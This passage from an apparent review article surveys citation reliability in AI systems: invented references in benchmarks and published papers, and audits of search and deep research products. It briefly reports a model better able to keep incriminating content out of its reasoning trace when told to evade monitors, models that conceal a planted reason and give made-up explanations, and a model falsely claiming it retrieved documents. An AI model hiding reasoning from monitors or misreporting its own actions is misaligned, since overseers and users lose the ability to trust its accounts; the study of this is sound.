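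This kind of monitoring depends on what the trace reveals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better able to control what the trace contains. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall, so it may well deceive users less. But a low deception rate from a monitor that reads traces is weaker evidence of honesty for Astra than it was for gpt-5-thinking.

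### Asking a model to explain itself

A user who can't see a model's reasoning trace has to rely on the reasons the model gives. To test whether those are accurate, researchers need to know the real reason, and the simplest way to know it is to supply it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by inserting sentences into the models' traces.

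The experiment used 50 requests for short lists, each with an item that the models almost always included. For the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that item was Albert Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave the item out, written as if it were the model's own thought. One version was hostile: "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN." The other gave a more plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. The model continued from the inserted thought, wrote its list, and then had to explain why Einstein was missing.

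The table shows how often each model still listed the expected item and how often it disclosed the planted reason.

| Model | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Disclosed hostile reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

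Without the planted reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the planted reason changed their answers. But they rarely mentioned it afterward, especially when it was hostile. Instead, they gave respectable explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields or preferring scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century.

The reported disclosure rates for plausible reasons may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they count 30,000 follow-ups, the same as the total number of altered answers. That count therefore seems to include lists that still named the item and so had no omission to explain. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, the model disclosed the plausible reason in about 63% of those cases, not 35%. The same correction raises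 its rate for hostile reasons only from 5% to 7%, so the main result holds.

Lack of access to the real reason probably doesn't fully explain why the models invented others. Some replies described the planted text, so it was still available in at least those cases. Qwen3-235B also disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as hostile ones, which suggests that a reason's content affects whether the model reports it. Hao and colleagues found that internal activity associated with deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was strong while the models made up explanations, which they interpret as systematic concealment. But training rewards polite and reasonable answers, and this alone could lead a model to replace a hateful reason with a respectable one, without any aim of hiding the hateful reason's influence.

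The location of the planted text also mattered. In a smaller case study, the researchers put the same kind of instruction in the user's message, and the model attributed the omission to the user's request. The model treated the decision as its own only when the text was in the reasoning trace.

All three models were open-weight, because the method requires access to the trace, and the questions were about famous people, companies and books. Reasons planted by an experimenter are also cruder than whatever normally leads a model to choose one item over another. A version for research papers could insert a reason to leave out Marlow and Tan's trial, ask for the best evidence on amber glasses, and then ask why the trial was missing. In ordinary use, someone who wants to know why a model chose one trial over another is better off checking its search log, if the product provides one. The log at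 least shows whether the model opened any other trials, while the model's explanation may sound the same whether or not it did.

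## Invented references in tests of models and in published papers

Researchers measure invented references by asking a model for references and checking whether the works exist, or by auditing published papers. With the first method, they know which model made each error, but the request is artificial. Audits capture real use, but they can't show which model or prompt produced an invented reference, or whether a model was involved at all.

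### Filling a gap in a biomedical paper

In September 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. The models dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and none had web search. A program looked up each title in four indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar. Any real paper counted, even if it wasn't the one removed.

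The table shows how the researchers sorted the 24,518 responses, with examples from the invented trial of amber glasses.

| Class | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Marlow and Tan's title, with an identifier that leads to their paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | Their title, but no identifier that leads to their paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | "Blue Light and Recovery Sleep", which matches no known paper | 55.4% |
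| Declined | A refusal to supply a reference | 1.7% |

The averages combine models with very different rates. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a work in 10.2% of responses, and Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral, did so in 98.4%. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%.

Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references partly because it declined 52.1% of the time. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a rate of 13.0%. If a user gains one point for each real paper and loses L points for each invented one, Opus 4.8 would average 0.377 − 0.102L points per request and Sonnet 4.5 at least 0.84 − 0.13L. Opus 4.8 would therefore do better only if L were more than about 16.

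This calculation counts every real paper as a success, even if the model got its details wrong. Verifiable references usually had the right journal (97.1%) and year (95.8%), but only 51.7% had the right authors. In the others, the model typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references about equally often (77.6% and 76.6%), but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

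The passages may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the researchers had removed an invented reference that they found in print, so there may have been no real paper that fit the gap. They had removed a real reference from the other 19, but the main paper reports only combined rates for the two groups. The models almost never reproduced the published inventions. The titles they produced had an average similarity of 0.34 to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the models made up new references instead of repeating ones from their training data.

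### Ten models and an instruction not to cite

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations that ten small and mid-sized models generated on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Most of these "hallucinated" citations probably referred to real papers. Naser scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of the citations below 80 scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 citations in that range, it found that 71 were real. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the hallucination rate from 56.8% to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5, and from about 42% to 17% for all ten models together. Only 6% of the citations below 80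 did not detectably resemble a known work.

The rates also mix two tasks. In the first, models listed papers from memory, and 55.0% of citations failed when the prompt asked for influential papers and 74.1% when it asked for recent advances. In the second, models picked five papers from a list of candidates that Naser supplied. The overall rate of 42% is lower than both rates from memory, so it must include citations from the second, easier task. The 55.0% and 74.1% are therefore better measures of how often these models fail from memory, though both come from the strict cutoff.

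The paper's best-known claim concerns a third condition, in which Naser did not ask for citations. None of the 3,030 answers contained one, and Naser concludes that asking for citations causes models to invent them. However, the instructions for this condition told the models, "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The result shows that the models followed this instruction, but it can't show what they do when a user doesn't mention citations. *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science* (Volk, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of ChatGPT, found that ChatGPT gave 18% of its references without being asked.

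### Evidence for medical claims

A model can also reach the right conclusion and support it with papers that don't exist. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 17 claims such as "diabetes causes renal disease". Clinicians had judged 11 of the claims supported. If a model agreed with a claim, it had to name the three papers with the strongest evidence and quote each one.

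| Model | Papers supplied | Real papers | Real papers that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 48 | 28 (58%) | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 26 (54%) | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 17 (37%) | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45 | 14 (31%) | 11 |
| Gemini Flash | 48 | 7 (15%) | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42 | 6 (14%) | 1 |
| Qwen | 46 | 5 (11%) | 3 |
| Mistral | 46 | 0 (0%) | 0 |

Ahmed and colleagues put the share of valid papers at 11% to 58%, but their counts show that none of the 46 papers Mistral cited existed, so the range should start at zero. Mistral still judged 12 of the 17 claims correctly, but a model that agreed with every claim would have scored 11.

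The researchers compared models with and without retrieval by asking each model whether it had retrieved outside documents. This is a weak method because models often give false accounts of what they did. Llama 4 Maverick reported retrieving several documents, yet 36 of the 42 papers it cited did not exist. The study is also small and the models are now old, so the results are more useful as a warning that correct answers can come with false support than as estimates for current models.

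### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

If models invent references because their training data contains too little about a subject, they should do so more often on less familiar topics. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. GPT-4o invented 4 of 68 references (6%) for major depressive disorder, which has a large research literature. It invented 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has received much less study.

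For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote one general review and one on digital treatments. Depression had the lowest rate of invented references in both. For binge eating disorder, the rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the one on digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, so the smaller differences could easily disappear if the researchers repeated the test. Of the 33 invented references that came with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, which made them harder to spot.

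Naser found a similar pattern, with a failure rate of 26.6% for AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, a field that publishes largely in subscription journals. Some of the gap may exist because the databases cover AI papers better than engineering papers and so recognize more of the real citations.

Volk and colleagues found the lowest rate of invented references. In October 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 29 questions about science in 40 simulated interviews, and 4 of the 664 references (0.6%) did not exist. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, links this result to topics with broad scientific consensus but describes the evidence as episodic.

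Consensus is probably only part of the explanation. Volk and colleagues asked for references on only three questions per interview, and the answers were very similar across interviews, so the 664 references probably include many repeats of the same few works. Some were reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization, which are easy to recall. They counted dead links separately, and 27% of the links led to an error page. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, used the same two models to write short papers on 42 mostly broad topics, such as Stonehenge and the health effects of e-cigarettes. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, so a broad topic doesn't guarantee a rate near 0.6%.

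### Two audits of published papers

Topaz also led an audit of biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

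Topaz and colleagues examined almost 2.5 million open-access papers. For each reference with a DOI or PubMed number, they checked whether the number led to the work described. If it did not, they searched for the title in four databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that this method identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Most affected papers therefore contained only one or two, although a paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 91% of the references flagged by the automated check were in fact invented. Topaz and colleagues note that invented references could also come from deliberate misconduct or paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

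Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a statistical approach. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections and searched for every title in scholarly databases. Some real works are missing from these databases, so an unmatched title isn't proof of invention. The researchers therefore used the period before language models came into wide use as a baseline. In simplified form, their estimate is:

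invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share in the baseline period

If 1% of references had no match in the baseline period and 1.4% have none now, the estimated share of invented references is 0.4%. The method can't identify which unmatched references are invented. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
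|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers, mostly in social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the total up to August comes from PubMed Central, where Zhao and colleagues examined a 10% sample. Roughly 150,000 would be a more accurate figure, since the method isn't precise to six digits.

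Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in biomedical papers in PubMed Central in one month, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in over three years of papers from the same archive. The main reason for the gap is probably that the *Lancet* audit only checked references with an identifier, which left out over a fifth of the 125.6 million references. An invented work has no identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried a false one. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum that shows the trend, and those of Zhao and colleagues as a rough estimate of the total.

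Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also raise that estimate. But Zhao and colleagues have evidence that AI is a major cause. The rate was higher in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more such signs. They consider their figures a lower bound because they accepted titles with small errors and any title that several other papers had cited.

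#### Who cites them and who catches them

The increase is spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. Invented references were more common in papers by small teams. Last authors on affected papers had 27% to 73% fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers, depending on the collection. Real researchers named in invented references tended to be prominent, with 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references.

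Checks before publication catch few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and report that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Some of these may have been real works missing from the databases, which editors had no reason to remove. Corrections after publication are even rarer. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

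### Conference papers checked by hand

Smaller audits can avoid much of this uncertainty by having people check each suspicious reference. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did this for 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major computational linguistics conferences. The number of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). More than half of the 2025 papers with invented references came from EMNLP, the last of the three conferences that year, where 3.7% of papers had at least one.

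These counts are also a minimum, because the researchers looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, and they gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Badalova and Mayr report that the problem continued the following year, when the organizers of ACL 2026 found citations of nonexistent works in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers.

An invented reference doesn't prove that a paper's authors used AI, because they could have copied it from Google Scholar. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" as an ACL 2024 publication. Another paper cited it. Such entries also make invented references harder to detect, because a database search will appear to confirm them. Zhao and colleagues found that references to nonexistent publications are increasingly common in Google Scholar.

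In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues applied a stricter standard to research on computing education. They counted a reference as invented only if they couldn't find the work and the reference contained provably false details, such as page numbers that didn't exist. In papers from the field's largest symposium, they found 3 such references in 2025 and 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Their work also shows why automatic matching needs human review. Of 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's data.

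### Why the rates in print are so much lower

The models in Topaz's test invented 55.4% of the references they were asked for, while the highest rate in any collection that Zhao and colleagues studied was 1.91%. The two figures have different denominators because the test counted only answers from models, but published reference lists also include works that authors found and read themselves. Authors also remove some invented references before submitting a paper. To measure how often models invent references in real use, researchers would need records of what the model proposed and what the author kept.

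Audits also miss misdescriptions of real papers, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common than invented references. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, 103 of the 369 papers that the models supplied were real and would pass an audit, but 36 of those didn't support the claim and only nine came with a genuine supporting quotation. Web search is likely to increase the share of citation errors that audits miss, because in tests by Fan and colleagues it removed most reference failures but left many unsupported descriptions of real papers. If future audits find a lower rate of invented references, that wouldn't show that citations had become more trustworthy to the same degree.

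## Audits of search and deep research systems

Most people use language models through products such as ChatGPT or Perplexity, which add web search, hidden instructions and a way of displaying sources. To audit such a product, researchers send it questions, save the answers with their links, and check whether the linked pages support the answers. Published figures for citation accuracy range from 31% to 94%. Some of that variation comes from real differences between products, but the same product can score 90% in one audit and 58% in another.

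### How DeepTRACE scores an answer

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used browser scripts to put 303 questions to nine search and deep research modes and record what a user would see. Of these questions, 168 were about public debates, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The results date from August 27, 2025.

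GPT-5 split each answer into statements and marked which were relevant to the question. The researchers then built two grids for each answer, one showing which sources each statement cited and the other showing which sources supported it. GPT-5 judged support by reading the full text of each source.

Suppose a product answers the question about amber glasses with four relevant statements and lists two sources, Marlow and Tan's paper and an encyclopedia article on night work.

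| Statement | Source cited | Source that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses with amber lenses slept 24 minutes longer a day | Marlow and Tan | Marlow and Tan |
| The nurses wore wrist monitors | Marlow and Tan | None |
| Night workers sleep less than day workers | Marlow and Tan | Encyclopedia |
| The trial lasted four weeks | None | Marlow and Tan |

Neither source supports the statement about wrist monitors, so 25% of the statements are unsupported. Only one of the three citations leads to a source that supports its statement, so citation accuracy is 33%. The statement about night workers lowers citation accuracy but doesn't count as unsupported, because a listed source supports it.

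The table shows the results for five deep research modes and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. The last two columns cover only the debate questions.

| System | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
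| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% | 69.7% | 16.4% |

The lowest citation accuracy, 31.4%, belongs to ordinary web search, so it isn't a result for deep research. (The paper's text also gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below its table.)

Perplexity's 97.5% rate of unsupported relevant statements is hard to reconcile with its other results. Its answers averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate, or three or four per answer. But GPT-5 marked only about seven statements per answer as relevant. If 97.5% of those had no support, only one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. The 97.5% and 58% figures can both be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that GPT-5 had not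 marked as relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem. DeepTRACE's finding that citations often point to the wrong source is therefore more reliable than its exact percentages of unsupported statements.

GPT-5's judgments of whether statements were supported agreed only moderately with human judgments, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks. About 15% of the links led to pages that the software couldn't read, often because of a paywall. A statement whose only source is such a page would presumably count as unsupported, so answers about journal articles could look worse than they are.

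### One-sided and overconfident answers

DeepTRACE counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it lacks statements for one of the two sides. It counts a one-sided answer as overconfident if its tone gets the top score on a five-point confidence scale. All the deep research modes gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions, but fewer than 20% of their answers were overconfident. Copilot was one-sided in 94.8% of cases and never overconfident, so a cautious tone doesn't mean that an answer covers both sides.

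Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same question. A list of reasons is arguably a proper reply to someone who asks why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, since the question asks for one side, but the user may not know how much the wording matters. Someone who asks why amber glasses fail to help night workers might get only the studies that found no benefit. The study's measure of overconfidence doesn't account for the strength of the evidence, so a confident answer on a settled question can be scored as overconfident.

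### Why the same product scores 90% and 58%

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier set of products on 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Citation accuracy for the four deep research products ranged from 78% to 90%. Of all the systems tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary search had the highest accuracy, at 94%, and Perplexity's search model Sonar Reasoning Pro had the lowest, at 39%.

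*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, produced lower scores. The table compares three products that appear in all three studies, although the models behind them changed between studies.

| Deep research product | Citation accuracy, DeepResearch Bench | Citation accuracy, DeepTRACE | Citation quality, DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% |
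| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 45.8% |

Even the order changes. OpenAI's product came last of the three in DeepResearch Bench and first in DeepTRACE a few months later.

The DRACO scores are not shares of correct citations. For each of its 100 tasks, experts wrote a checklist with an average of 39 items, about five of them on citations, and gave each item a weight. A judging model then decided which items the answer met:

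score = total weight of items met / total of all positive weights

A checklist for grading an answer about amber glasses might give 10 points for citing Marlow and Tan's paper, 5 for citing a guideline on shift work, and −10 for relying on a seller's website. An answer that meets only the first item scores 10/15, or 67%, whether its other citations are good or bad. Perplexity's best citation score rises from 64.6% to 75.1% when every item counts equally instead of being weighted.

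DeepResearch Bench merges statements that report the same fact from the same page. Like HALLUHARD, it ignores uncited claims, so a product can score well by citing rarely. The citation score in *DREAM* (2026) penalizes this. Smolagents Open Deep Research, an open-source system running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored under 5 out of 100 for citations because it rarely linked a claim to a source, but 58 for factuality.

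A long report can also contain many errors even when a high percentage of its citations are supported. Gemini's reports in DeepResearch Bench averaged 111 supported citations. At 81% accuracy, that implies about 25 unsupported ones per report, compared with three or four for Perplexity.

The questions also differed. More than half of DeepTRACE's were leading questions about public debates, while DRACO's came from real requests to Perplexity's product that had left users dissatisfied. That choice made DRACO harder for Perplexity, as did a rule that sent checklists back for revision if its product scored above 90%. Still, Perplexity designed the test around its own users' requests, and its product ranked first. DRACO's ranking stayed the same under three judging models, but the scores varied substantially. Researchers would have to put one set of reports through all three scoring methods to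 find out how much each of these choices matters.

### Cited pages that do not exist

Checking whether a cited web page exists requires less judgment. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. If an address didn't work, they searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for an old copy. They classed the address as stale if they found one and as hallucinated if they didn't.

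| System | Dead addresses | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research systems invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But nearly three-quarters of the deep research addresses came from Gemini, and OpenAI's rate was below the average for ordinary search, so the finding is about Gemini rather than deep research systems in general. The researchers also call their rates lower bounds, but the archive has gaps, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented.

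To compare academic and professional fields, they collected another 168,000 URLs from three models' answers to experts' questions. The share of dead URLs ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In healthcare, the share was 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Rao and colleagues then gave the same three models a checking tool, urlhealth, and let them correct their own citations in answers to 435 questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The starting rates differ from those in the field comparison because the tool classifies failures differently. The paper's breakdown of the final answers lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, so "under 2%" is a safer summary than the "under 1%" in the abstract. The tool couldn't classify 10% to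 20% of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

The method depends on the model acting on urlhealth's warnings. In a preliminary test, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool also doesn't check what a page contains, so a model could replace a dead link with a working but irrelevant one.

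### Newer models and stronger claims

Most recent models cite links that work, but the linked pages often don't support the models' claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in its own research agent, so its results describe models rather than products. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of claims that the page supported was much lower, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2 at 59%.

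Those scores depend partly on a strict rule. Onweller and colleagues treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. If an answer about amber glasses opens with a general remark on night work and then cites Marlow and Tan for the 24 minutes, the remark counts as unsupported unless their paper supports it too.

When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The paper's average drop of "approximately 42%" is in percentage points. In relative terms, the share fell by more than three-quarters for GPT-5.4 and by just over a quarter for Opus 4.6.

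*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on overstatement. The researchers extracted the main conclusions from each agent-written report, then had one agent search the cited documents for support and another search for limits and counterevidence. A judging model scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. Suppose a report concludes that amber glasses improve sleep, citing Marlow and Tan along with a trial in which factory workers got no benefit. A checker that looked only for support might accept the conclusion, but this method should rate it as less faithful.

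The table shows their results on ResearcherBench, a set of questions about current scientific research.

| System | Materially overstated (3 or higher) | Severely overstated (4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 52% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

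These rates cover only the conclusions of each report, where overstatement is most likely. Gemini also cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models, which gave the skeptical agent more chances to find problems. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the number of documents had almost no relation to the score among reports from the same system. Singha Roy and colleagues suggest that reading sources in full reduces overstatement. But Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and had one of the lowest rates, so something else must account for much of the difference between systems.

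*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine products in November on 40 tasks. On evidence, which covers the quality of sources and how well they support the claims, ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86 out of 100, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. LongCat-DeepResearch came second with 84, but several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes it. The automated judge matched human preferences on evidence in only 59% of comparisons, its worst result among the five qualities it assessed. The scores are therefore a rough guide to which products support their claims well.

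### Products that change and causes that stay hidden

An audit describes a product as it was when researchers tested it. Du and colleagues recorded their collection dates because companies reveal little about when they update their products. Results also depend on how researchers access a product. DRACO tested Perplexity's live product but used APIs for its competitors, and it tested Claude without its research mode because Anthropic offered no API for that mode.

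Two audits from 2026 found such different citation rates for Perplexity that reading only one would give the wrong idea of how often it cites its sources. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked about mental health, and only one of Perplexity's 380 answers had no citation. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of which websites AI products cite, collected 58,590 answers from Perplexity between June and September, and 96% of them had no citations.

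Hidden instructions can also change how often a model searches the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 825 of them and GPT-5.3-chat for 140. OpenAI's o4-mini searched for 634 prompts under its own instructions but only 478 under those copied from GPT-5.3-chat. A company could therefore make a model answer many more prompts from memory by editing instructions that users never see.

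Most audited questions are about energy policy, consumer products or company finances rather than particular papers, and ordinary web pages are often enough to answer them. Zyskind's test of whether research questions had already been studied is closer to questions about papers. GPT-6 Astra described only 8% of the questions from newly accepted papers as open when it searched for itself, but 30% when Zyskind supplied the same papers it had found. The searching itself therefore seems to have made Astra more likely to treat a new question as already answered.

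An audit that checks each citation against the cited page also can't detect missing evidence. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that every citation can be accurate even when the sources are an unrepresentative sample. If five trials of amber glasses found no benefit, a report that describes only Marlow and Tan's trial could still score 100% on citation accuracy.

Finally, auditors usually see only the finished answer. If it contains the false claim that the nurses wore wrist monitors, the model may have relied on memory, misread the paper or copied the mistake from another page. Amani and colleagues found that some claims in real chats matched search results that the answer didn't cite. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting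 materials. Auditors can't tell from the finished text how such a mismatch arose. Researchers can trace an error to one agent in a chain, as Hirsch and colleagues have done, but they need the notes that the agents pass to each other, which commercial products rarely reveal.

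## Why the error rate changes with the task

In the tests by Fan and colleagues, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of hallucinated claims from 84.0% to 29.6%. The model, the questions and the judge were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from the search. Rates from two separate studies can't be compared this way, because the studies usually define an error differently. Other researchers have made similar comparisons within one study, varying the number of documents, the length of the answer or the wording of the request.

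Such a comparison can show that a feature of the task matters, but not why. Fan and colleagues suspect that models with search still misdescribe papers because they can't open the PDFs. This is a conjecture until someone gives the same models the full papers and repeats the questions.

### One document or many

A deep research system draws on many documents for a single report. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, which were the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May.

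The researchers tested each agent only against its own inputs. An agent that accurately repeats a false note passes the test, and the agent that wrote the note fails it. For each sampled sentence, GPT-5 mini acted as the judge and worked through these steps:

1. Copy out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
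2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear on the sentence. If these don't support it, the error is insufficient citations.

Suppose the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report, receives three notes on amber glasses. One cites Marlow and Tan for the 24 minutes of extra sleep, and another cites a second trial in which factory workers got no benefit. The third is an uncited claim that night workers sleep less than day workers. The orchestrator could make any of the four errors with these notes.

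| Error | Sentence in the report | Citation attached |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The nurses wore wrist monitors | Marlow and Tan |
| Uncited input reliance | Night workers sleep less than day workers | Marlow and Tan |
| Uncited output | Nurses with amber lenses slept 24 minutes longer | None |
| Insufficient citations | Amber lenses helped nurses but not factory workers | Marlow and Tan |

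Only the sentence about wrist monitors lacks support in the notes. The others may well be true, but a reader can't confirm them from the citations.

The researchers sampled up to ten outputs per agent from each of 20 tasks. The table shows how often each agent made an error.

| Agent's job | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
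| Summarize one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize several search results together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Plan the report | 22.0% | – | – |
| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assemble the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

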